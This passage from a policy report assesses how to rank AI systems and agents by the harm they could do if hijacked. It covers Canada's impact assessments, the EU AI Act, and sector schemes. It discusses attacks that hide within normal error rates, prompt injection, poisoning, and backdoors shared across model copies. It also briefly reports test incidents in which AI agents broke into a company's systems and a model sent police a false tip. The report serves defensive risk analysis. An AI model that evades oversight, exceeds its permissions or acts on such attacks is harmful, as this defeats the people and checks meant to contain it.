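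Two or three assessments are too few to show how common these faults are, but the Secretariat has treated quality and compliance as problems. Its page on the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a guide meant to make answers better and more consistent. The directive's fourth review aimed in part to increase and verify departments' compliance, according to its survey questions. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, had already listed expert reviews and the timing of publication among the challenges. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments' assessments are meant to be available on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

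There is much less evidence on whether assessments change decisions. The published forms record answers and duties, but not what a department would have built without the assessment. Level II required an expert review of the pay assistant and imposed several duties to inform people, but it did not require anyone to approve the system before it ran. The claims model's level required little beyond a published explanation. A good study would follow many projects from their first assessment at the design stage to the second before launch, and count how often a department changed or dropped a system because of the findings. Counting how often departments removed a system's permissions would be particularly useful.

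### A short module on subversion

An organisation could keep its existing assessment and add four questions, which use the same quantities as blast radius.

| Quantity | Question | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | If someone else controlled this system, what is the worst thing it could do with its present access? | Separate estimates for money, physical safety, private data and lost services |
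| Reach | Which accounts, systems, data and people could it affect, including through anyone who acts on its output without checking? | A list of permissions exported from the systems that grant them |
| Time to interruption | Who or what would stop it, and how long would that take over a holiday weekend? | The result of a drill with planted harmful actions |
| Reversibility | How much of the harm could people undo with records and backups that the system cannot alter? | The result of a test restoration |

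The claims model shows what these questions would add. In its answer on economic effects, the department describes the worst case as the model wrongly finding no change for a claimant who is owed more. That is an ordinary error affecting one person, but a subverted model could do the same to every claimant who is owed money.

The department reports about 300,000 recalculations a year. Suppose the model handled all of them, 5% would reveal an underpayment, and the average underpayment was $400. A subverted model that marked every claim as "no change" would withhold 300,000 × 0.05 × $400 = $6 million a year, or about $115,000 a week. Officers already check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will not change. If those checks exposed the problem after four weeks, the loss would be about $460,000. If the model could not alter the list of closed claims, the department could reopen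 them and pay what it owed, but late payment would not fully compensate someone who had missed a rent payment.

An attacker could prolong the harm by withholding money from only a few claimants each week. The department reports that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, so officers presumably expect some mistakes, and the attack might stay within the normal error rate for months. The model's access to other systems could matter even more. If its account can only read claims, the worst outcome may be a leak of personal information. If it can also change payment details, the attacker could steal benefits, and the $460,000 estimate could be far too low. The department's published answers establish only that the model connects to other systems.

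The module would need different scoring rules from Canada's questionnaire. Officials who do not know an answer must currently choose the lowest-scoring option. On questions about reach, this would reward a department for never checking what its system can do, so an unknown answer should count as the worst plausible one until someone has checked. The 15% deduction should not apply either, because a payment cap that the system cannot change already lowers the estimate of severity, and consulting more stakeholders does not lower it. The module's result should also be able to raise a system's level by itself, as under a maximum rule.

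Officials might answer more questions by copying more paragraphs. Asking for evidence makes copying harder, since an official cannot submit a general statement about efficiency in place of an exported list of permissions, but it also makes the module more expensive. A department could limit the cost by starting with the list of permissions, which software can often produce, and requiring drills and test restorations only where the list shows that the system could do serious harm.

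The module should also cover systems that make no administrative decisions. Canada could start with its first public register of where and how the federal government uses AI, published in November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Departments could answer the four questions for every entry. They publish the full answers to the existing assessments, but they should not do so here, because a list of each system's permissions and the time needed to stop it would help an attacker choose a target. They could publish the resulting tier and give the details only to security staff and auditors.

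## Risk classes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also sorts AI systems by risk, but it attaches legal duties to its classes and bans some practices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider determines a system's class before selling it, and national authorities can check the result.

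| Class | What puts a system or model in it | Main consequence | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Use for a banned practice, such as social scoring | A ban | 2 February 2025; two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment | Risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and an assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |
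| High-risk listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Its provider intends it for a use on the list | Much the same duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | It deals directly with people or generates content | People must know that they are dealing with AI, and generated content must carry a mark | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | It is among the most capable models, or the European Commission designates it | Evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and security for the model | 2 August 2025 |

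A system can be in several classes at once, and the Act imposes hardly any duties for a system that is in none. The transparency duties do little to address subversion, because a customer who knows that a chatbot is an AI system still cannot tell whether someone has hijacked it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model of system. A company might therefore buy an agent for a listed use in late 2027, give it much wider permissions a year later and still have none of these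 duties, since the agent's design would not have changed.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so it could apply to a sales agent that learned in training to pressure customers. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* warns that developers may have to build in safeguards to keep agents from manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities.

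Two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 go further, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law, even without intending such output, if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain that providers must also consider foreseeable ways around those safeguards. Like a ranking by harm if subverted, this test depends on what people can make a system do against its provider's wishes. The rules for high-risk systems mostly lack such a test.

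### What happens when a safety component fails

The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require a third-party assessment.

A component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also counts if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. The high-risk rules come closest to addressing subversion with this second criterion, because it depends on the harm a misbehaving system could do, regardless of its provider's intent.

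The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates what counts as a safety component with AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function. The same goes for AI that times a lift's doors, even if its provider only wants the lift to run efficiently. AI that schedules a home's heating is not a safety component if its failure would only leave people cold or with a higher bill.

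An attacker who controlled the gas appliance could cause the same explosion as a fault could, so the test puts the appliance in the right class. The Commission also accepts that a malfunction can have an outside cause, although its example is an unexpected data format, not an attack.

The test works less well where the harm requires many devices to act together, because considering the failure of one device doesn't reveal that harm. The Commission expects most AI in home thermostats to fall outside the high-risk class. But if a million thermostats depended on one supplier's model and each controlled a 2-kilowatt electric heater, an attacker who subverted the model could switch on every heater at once. That would add up to 2 gigawatts to demand, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Independent faults in the same thermostats would be scattered over months and would inconvenience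 one household at a time.

The test also leaves out theft, because the Commission does not count purely financial loss as endangerment. It no longer brings machinery directly under the Act's main high-risk requirements, because the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I in July 2026. They told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

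### Listed uses and intended purpose

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission, the "only relevant determinant" for classifying a system under Annex III is whether its intended purpose includes one of these uses. The provider sets that purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

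A system's permissions therefore don't directly affect its risk class. A recruitment screener that can only read and score job applications is high-risk, because Annex III lists recruitment. The treasury assistant from earlier sections, which prepares transfers of up to $20 million, is not high-risk, because Annex III has no entry for a company's own payments. That would not change if the company let the assistant make the transfers without approval.

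Classifying systems by intended purpose is practical because a provider has to know its duties before it sells a system, when it cannot know which accounts and databases each customer will connect. The deployer does know, but it takes on a provider's duties only in a few situations, such as when it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and giving an agent an administrator's password does not by itself change its purpose.

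The draft is stricter about human approval than some of the scoring schemes described earlier. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person to check its work, because the system's purpose stays the same. This rule suits a ranking by potential harm, since an approver who accepts almost every request provides little protection.

### Critical infrastructure

In critical infrastructure, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission interprets this narrowly, to cover only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and are used by an operator that a government has designated as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* briefing points out that the same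 system falls outside the class when any other operator uses it. The designation condition makes some sense in a ranking by consequence, since governments designate operators partly by how many people depend on them.

The requirement of direct protection is harder to defend. Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how fine the distinctions can be:

| System | High-risk? | Why |
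|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Finds anomalies in electricity grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to what the operator knows |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid | No | It has no direct link to potential harm |
| Monitors the grid's communication networks for intruders | No | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
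| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |

The two anomaly detectors could run on the same model with the same data and access, and a hijacker could use either to hide a developing fault from the control room. Even more strangely, the Commission leaves out the imbalance forecaster while acknowledging that a malfunction could affect grid stability and, through it, the electricity supply.

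That conclusion may have to change. Two months after the draft appeared, the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to Article 6 under which AI systems count as safety components if their failure "would endanger health and safety". The paragraph limits another new one, which excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience and efficiency, and legislators may have intended it to do nothing more. But if a failed forecast could cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home, a regulator could argue that the forecasting system is now a safety component.

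### Security agents with administrator rights

The Act's recitals explain its articles and guide how courts read them. Under Recital 55, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". The European Commission applies this to tools that lure attackers into a decoy system or detect unauthorised access.

Suppose an electricity company installs an AI agent that watches its networks and disconnects any infected computer. To do this, the agent needs administrator rights on the computers that operate the grid. On the Commission's reading of the Act, the agent is not high-risk, because its purpose is solely cybersecurity. But few other agents in the company could do as much damage if an attacker took them over. The attacker could use this one to disconnect the control room's computers or switch off the alarms that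 would reveal a second attack.

The Commission's example, a network monitor, is safer because it only alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid. A regulator could argue that an agent with access rights to those systems is a different case, but neither the recital nor the draft makes the exclusion depend on access.

The exclusion has a reasonable motive, since heavy duties could discourage infrastructure companies from using tools that make them safer. But it does not extend to the regulated products of Annex I, where the European Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people. A security agent inside a medical device might therefore be high-risk while a more powerful one at an electricity company is not.

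### The exception in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system from the high-risk class, even though its purpose is on the list, if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
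- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The exception does not apply to regulated products or to systems that profile people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or performance at work. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the four conditions narrowly and in light of their common rationale, that the system does not materially influence a decision. The exception does not depend on any further assessment of how much harm the system could do.

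One of the draft's examples is a system that scans visa applications, files each document in a fixed folder and marks exact duplicates. It could be exempt if it does not rank, hide or evaluate anything. The exemption is sensible for a system that works as intended, but filing documents may require an account that can also move or delete them. A hijacker could then remove the evidence that supports thousands of applications. This would greatly influence decisions, yet the exemption depends on the filing task the provider describes.

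A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept both duties, and authorities can still ask to see the reasoning. The provider does not have to list the system's permissions in that document.

### General-purpose and linked agents

The draft guidelines address two ways a provider might try to avoid the high-risk class. One is to sell a system for almost any purpose without mentioning any of the listed uses. The European Commission would treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote them.

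This rule could bring many general-purpose agents into the high-risk class, but whether it does depends on how companies market them. Two companies could sell the same agent with the same tools. If one advertises it for "any office task" and the other consistently and credibly limits it to bookkeeping, only the first company's agent would be high-risk, although a hijacker could do equal harm with either.

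A provider might also try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. For example, it could use one agent to collect job applications, another to summarise them and a third to recommend candidates, then claim that the first two only do preparatory work. The European Commission would assess the three as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

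Like the reach map from an earlier section, the Commission's approach follows connections between agents, but it treats linked agents as one system only if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If the agent that collects applications could also pass instructions to a payments agent, a thief could use that link, but it would not affect the risk class.

The draft guidelines are neither final nor binding. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission delayed publishing the draft until 19 May to incorporate comments from interested parties, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The Commission then extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas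 Banka, still listed only the draft in August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version won't be binding either, because it will give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Resistance to attack

Article 15 addresses subversion directly by requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead the model. Prompt injection is not on that list by name, but it is plainly an outsider's attempt to alter what a system does.

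Article 15's duty to resist attack applies only to systems that count as high-risk, and the damage an attack could do has little influence on whether a system counts. The recruitment screener's provider will therefore have to defend it against poisoning, while the treasury assistant's provider will have no such duty under the Act. Article 15's reference to unauthorised third parties also does not describe unwanted goals that arise in training. For those, a provider would have to rely on the Act's more general requirements on robustness and risk management.

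Other EU law partly fills the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and most of its duties start in December 2027. The July 2026 amendments confirm that, under certain conditions, a high-risk system that meets those requirements also complies with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act does not depend on the AI Act's classes, so it can also cover agents that are not high-risk. It makes products harder to attack, but it does not identify which agents would do the most harm if hijacked.

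### Models with systemic risk

The Act has a separate class for general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which most agents run. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

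6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says such factors can be decisive. Here the Act takes account of what a model can do, regardless of what its provider intends it for.

Annex XIII also covers how widely businesses use a model, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The shared model in the earlier example of 10,000 small firms with bookkeeping agents would just meet this threshold, even if no individual agent looked dangerous. But if the firms all bought their agents from one software company, that company could be the model developer's only registered customer. The EU's rules for suppliers to financial firms cover this case better because they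 count dependence through subcontractors.

Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers who follow it must always assess. The Commission points to several measures in the code on autonomous capabilities and agentic use. The European Parliament and Council note that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

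These duties apply to the model and its developer, so they work best against causes that affect every copy, such as a backdoor. They do little about a customer that gives an agent far more access than it needs. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities generally still supervise agents that other companies build on that model. As a result, no single body sees all the systems that would fail if the model did.

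### Research, testing and the July 2026 incidents

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This distinction matters because the incidents of July 2026 all happened during tests.

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered the whole evaluation. A regulator could reply that a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once its agents act on another company's live systems. That reply is harder to make because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the break-in. The exemption would be a weaker defence for the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to police, because that model was already on sale. However, the tip was a form sent to police in Philadelphia,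 so EU law may not apply at all.

Whether a model has been released is a poor criterion for ranking it by the harm it could do. An unreleased model with internet access can do as much harm as a released one, and its developer may not yet know its capabilities or have finished its safeguards.

### Whether the Act is ready for agents

The criticism that the Act is not ready for agents starts with its reliance on a system's intended purpose. Legislators could reasonably expect a credit-scoring program to only score credit. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a company card can do many things its provider never described, and its user may give it different tasks every day.

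A related criticism concerns groups of agents. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, recalls a crash in which trading algorithms wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no single system malfunctioned. A test based on component failure would not detect this problem. The draft's rule on linked agents might not cover it either, because the algorithms belonged to different companies and had no common purpose.

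The European Commission says the Act needs no separate category for agents because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. An agent intended for a high-risk use will be subject to the same requirements as any other high-risk system, and further requirements may apply to the model it runs on. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and is funding technical work on how to evaluate their safety and security.

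This rebuts the claim that the Act doesn't cover agents at all, but not the objection that it puts them in the wrong risk classes. The treasury assistant meets the Act's definition of an AI system, yet the high-risk duties don't apply to it.

The Commission can also extend Annex III without new legislation, and it must review the list every year. Article 7(2) sets out what it must consider, including how widely a system is used, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily the outcome could be reversed. These criteria cover much of what determines blast radius, but they omit permissions and how long it would take to stop a system.

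The Commission's power to add uses is narrower than the criteria suggest. As the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* shows, it can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of systems already on the list. The Commission could probably add security agents that control the electricity grid, because critical infrastructure is one of the areas. It could not add the treasury assistant, or a coding agent whose flawed work enters thousands of companies' software, because no area covers them.

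Adding an area to the Act's high-risk list would require the European Parliament and Council to amend the Act, and the Commission must report by August 2028 on whether they should. They could follow the model of the bans that took effect in December 2026 and classify an agent as high-risk if its permissions make serious harm a foreseeable result of hijacking, unless limits outside the agent would prevent that harm. The main difficulty is that only deployers know those permissions, so they would have to classify the agents themselves. A bank could manage that, but a small firm with one bookkeeping agent would probably need its software supplier to set safe limits by default.

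## Tiers in banking, medicine, aviation and infrastructure

Regulators of banks, medical devices and aircraft matched scrutiny to potential harm long before the AI Act, and they can take more account of what a failure would do in their own sector. Their schemes measure different things, with bank supervisors starting from the decisions a model informs and aviation engineers from what a failure would do to the aircraft.

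### Banking

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should manage their models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default, and model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. The supervisors expected more rigorous management where a model materially affected business decisions and its failure would seriously damage the bank's finances.

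"Misused" here mainly means applied to the wrong task, as when a bank uses a model of mortgage losses to predict credit card losses. The supervisors warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. They were not writing about subversion, but the warning applies to it. If a subverted model overstated a trading desk's profits, the traders who knew the model best would have little reason to challenge it.

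In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, published as Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A model's materiality now depends on two things:

- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio affected.
- Purpose is what the model is for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier.

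For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than record it and watch for changes that could make it material. More material models need more rigorous testing, validation and monitoring.

The agencies assess a model's materiality separately from its inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. This separation suits a ranking by the harm a subverted model could do, because a simple model that prices $50 billion of mortgages can do far more damage than a complex one that prices $5 million of art loans. But materiality based on exposure covers only harm that comes through the model's output. Running the mortgage model under an account that can read every customer's file would not raise its materiality.

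A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the treasury assistant from earlier sections would get no materiality rating. A simple script that pays invoices by fixed rules wouldn't get one either, because the agencies also exclude software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything excluded. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that excluded systems are not exempt from supervisors' general expectations.

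Those expectations don't specify which agents a bank should examine first. OCC (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. By June, supervisors were raising AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, then gave them questions and risk tiers for their examiners.

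On 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for OCC examiners, aimed mainly at the systems SR 26-2 leaves out. In the framework, OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" increase. Banks may classify a system by those consequences, by how much agency they have transferred to it and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

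Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could consider, including reversibility, the scope of the system's permissions and its connections to other systems. A bank may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the points an attacker could exploit. These factors cover most of what determines blast radius. The main weakness is that the OCC sets no enforceable requirements, so a bank can leave permissions out of its assessment without breaking any rule. SR 26-2 is not binding either, and is mostly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

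An AI system's materiality to one bank can also differ from the harm it could do to the financial system. Nagaraj and Lee model institutions that share a foundation model and can pass harm to one another. When each decides for itself, these institutions spend too little on preventing irreversible harm, and the shortfall grows with the harm each could pass on. Suppose removing a dangerous permission would cost a bank $3 million and save an expected $2 million for that bank and $10 million for others. The bank would have a financial reason to refuse, even though the total expected savings exceed the cost. The model has not been fitted to real data, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act addresses part of the problem by ranking technology suppliers across the financial sector.

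### Medicine

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published four categories for software that is a medical device in its own right. The category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and what role the software's output plays. Guidance on the EU's medical device rules matches each combination to an EU device class, shown in brackets below.

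| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next clinical step | Output informs a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (class III) | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) |
| Serious | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |

For example, software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan is in category IV. If it only moves suspicious scans to the front of a specialist's queue, it is in category III, because it drives what happens next but leaves the diagnosis to the specialist.

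The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by their intended use and the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Manufacturers usually have to show that a class II device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and class III devices usually need full approval backed by clinical evidence. The FDA put the first AI product for stroke triage in class II in 2018, whereas the EU guidance would put such a product in class IIb, the EU's second-highest class. For all three EU classes in the table, an outside body must assess the manufacturer.

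The international categories are based on the harm software could do by being wrong in its intended role. A hijacker who controlled the stroke software could move every real stroke to the back of the queue. The category reflects that harm reasonably well, since delayed treatment can kill. But the software may also have access to the hospital's image archive, and deleting the archive could disrupt care for patients who never had a stroke. The grid also doesn't include the number of patients, so the software has the same category in one clinic as in 500 hospitals.

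Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices are separate from the rules that set a device's class. Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers seeking to market an internet-capable device to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. EU rules require devices of every class to be protected against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must meet these requirements to sell a device, but the harm an attacker could do with it does not by itself raise its class.

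The FDA's cybersecurity guidance contains two useful ideas for ranking systems by consequence. The FDA advises manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks. It also asks them to show how their design deals with an attack that harms many patients at once.

Pacemakers are already in the highest medical device class, so their class doesn't show whether an attack could harm one patient or thousands. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the US for a software update, because someone nearby could have changed a patient's pacing or drained the battery. The FDA knew of no patients harmed. An attacker had to be close to each patient, which limited how fast harm could spread, but a malicious update from the manufacturer would not have had that limit.

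### Aviation

Aircraft engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect normally determines the function's development assurance level, from A to E. For large aeroplanes, each effect also has a target for how rare it must be. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets how many objectives developers must meet at each level.

| Level | Effect of failure | Target frequency per flight hour | Software objectives |
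|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | Below 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Below 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
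| E | None | None | 0 |

The higher levels also require stronger evidence. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a software decision can independently change the result. Like safety integrity levels in industry, these levels require stricter development instead of setting a failure rate for software bugs.

A neural network fits this approach poorly, because nobody can trace each of its learned parameters to a written requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on additional objectives for AI, and in November 2025 it began consulting on how to turn them into rules. Its 2024 concept paper classifies AI systems by how they share authority with the human user:

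| AI level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user perceive or analyse a situation | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, alerting the user when intervention is needed | Limited |
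| 3B | Decides and acts without human supervision | None |

Suppose a neural network uses a camera to find the runway. In one product, it only displays the runway's position, and the pilot flies the landing. In thick fog, a false position could lead the pilot to hit the ground before seeing the mistake, so the effect is catastrophic and the assurance level is A. The AI level is only 1A, because the pilot makes every decision. In another product, the same network lands the aircraft by itself after the pilot loses consciousness. Its assurance level is also A, but its AI level is 3B. A third system, which adjusts decorative cabin lighting without supervision, has an AI level of 3B and an assurance level of E.

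Averaging the two scales could give the fog display and the cabin lights similar scores, just as it tied the treasury assistant with the agent that sends reminders. Aviation avoids this by using the scales for different purposes. The assurance level determines how strictly engineers develop and test the system, while the AI level determines what else they have to show about how people and the system work together, such as whether pilots understand its output and can take over.

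The scales are not completely independent, because the effect of a failure depends partly on whether the crew can correct it. If pilots used the runway display only in clear weather, they could compare it with the view outside, and engineers might rate a false position as major instead of catastrophic. The assurance level would then drop from A to C because the engineers expect pilots to notice the error.

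The expectation that people will intervene can be badly wrong. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight. Two crashes involving MCAS killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem quickly, but had not tested how they would respond to the several alerts a failed sensor could set off at once. The accidents show how counting on human intervention can put a dangerous function in too low a tier, although MCAS was not AI and nobody had hijacked it.

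Assurance levels deal with faults and development errors. A separate security process covers deliberate electronic interference, and European certification standards for large aeroplanes have had a specific provision on it since 2020. Engineers can rate the effect of an attack on the same scale as a fault, from catastrophic to no effect, but they have to reconsider whether their backups would fail independently. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below one in a billion. That calculation no longer applies if both channels use a neural network with the same backdoor, because one trigger disables both.

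### Infrastructure

An executive order of October 2023 told the US agency responsible for each critical infrastructure sector to examine how AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The agencies had limited success. At a workshop on the subject, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that organisations were often unsure how to combine guidance on AI risk with guidance on cybersecurity. Responsibility for AI risk was also unclear, and one participant compared it to a "hot potato" that executives pass around.

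The Government Accountability Office reviewed the resulting assessments in December 2024. None had fully evaluated risk, because none had measured both the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood. An agency could list a hijacked pump controller and a faulty customer chatbot as risks without showing which was worse. For a ranking by consequence, the missing magnitudes matter more than the missing likelihoods. The office recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance to the agencies, and the department agreed. A month later, President Trump revoked the order that required the assessments.

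In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance covers design rather than ranking. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, plan for AI failures and consider risks such as poisoned data and prompt injection. They also say large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings.

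The agencies set no tiers, but some of their advice limits what a subverted AI system could reach. They recommend sending data out of the control network for analysis without giving the outside AI system persistent access to that network. If the system only received data over a one-way link, someone who subverted it could give operators false warnings but could not open a valve. An assessor could therefore rank that system mainly by what operators do with its warnings.

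Sharma and Pursiainen come closer to a tiering rule by matching four kinds of human oversight to the consequences of an error and the time available to respond. Besides the full automation, supervision and mandatory approval described earlier, they include "human-in-command", in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must hand over a decision. They recommend it for crises such as large-scale failures, where the trade-offs are political and ethical as well as technical. However, these kinds of oversight cannot serve as consequence tiers, because grid balancing is too fast for anything but full automation, yet a subverted balancing system could black out a city.

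The newest proposal, the Carnegie Endowment's *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 3 December 2026), compares the spread of AI through infrastructure with the way utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. It calls on US governments and companies to build in resilience now, before changes become too expensive. It also raises the concern that power grids and AI depend on each other, because grids increasingly use AI and AI data centres need power. If a grid's recovery depended on an AI service that had lost electricity, each could delay the other's return.

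Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. So a system's rank can change even if the system does not. Suppose a water utility has enough trained staff to run its pumps by hand within two hours of an attack. If it cuts those jobs and has to bring in contractors, the switch might take two days. The AI system would have the same permissions, but interrupting it would take 24 times as long. The utility should reassess its AI systems when it cuts staff, as well as when it buys new software.

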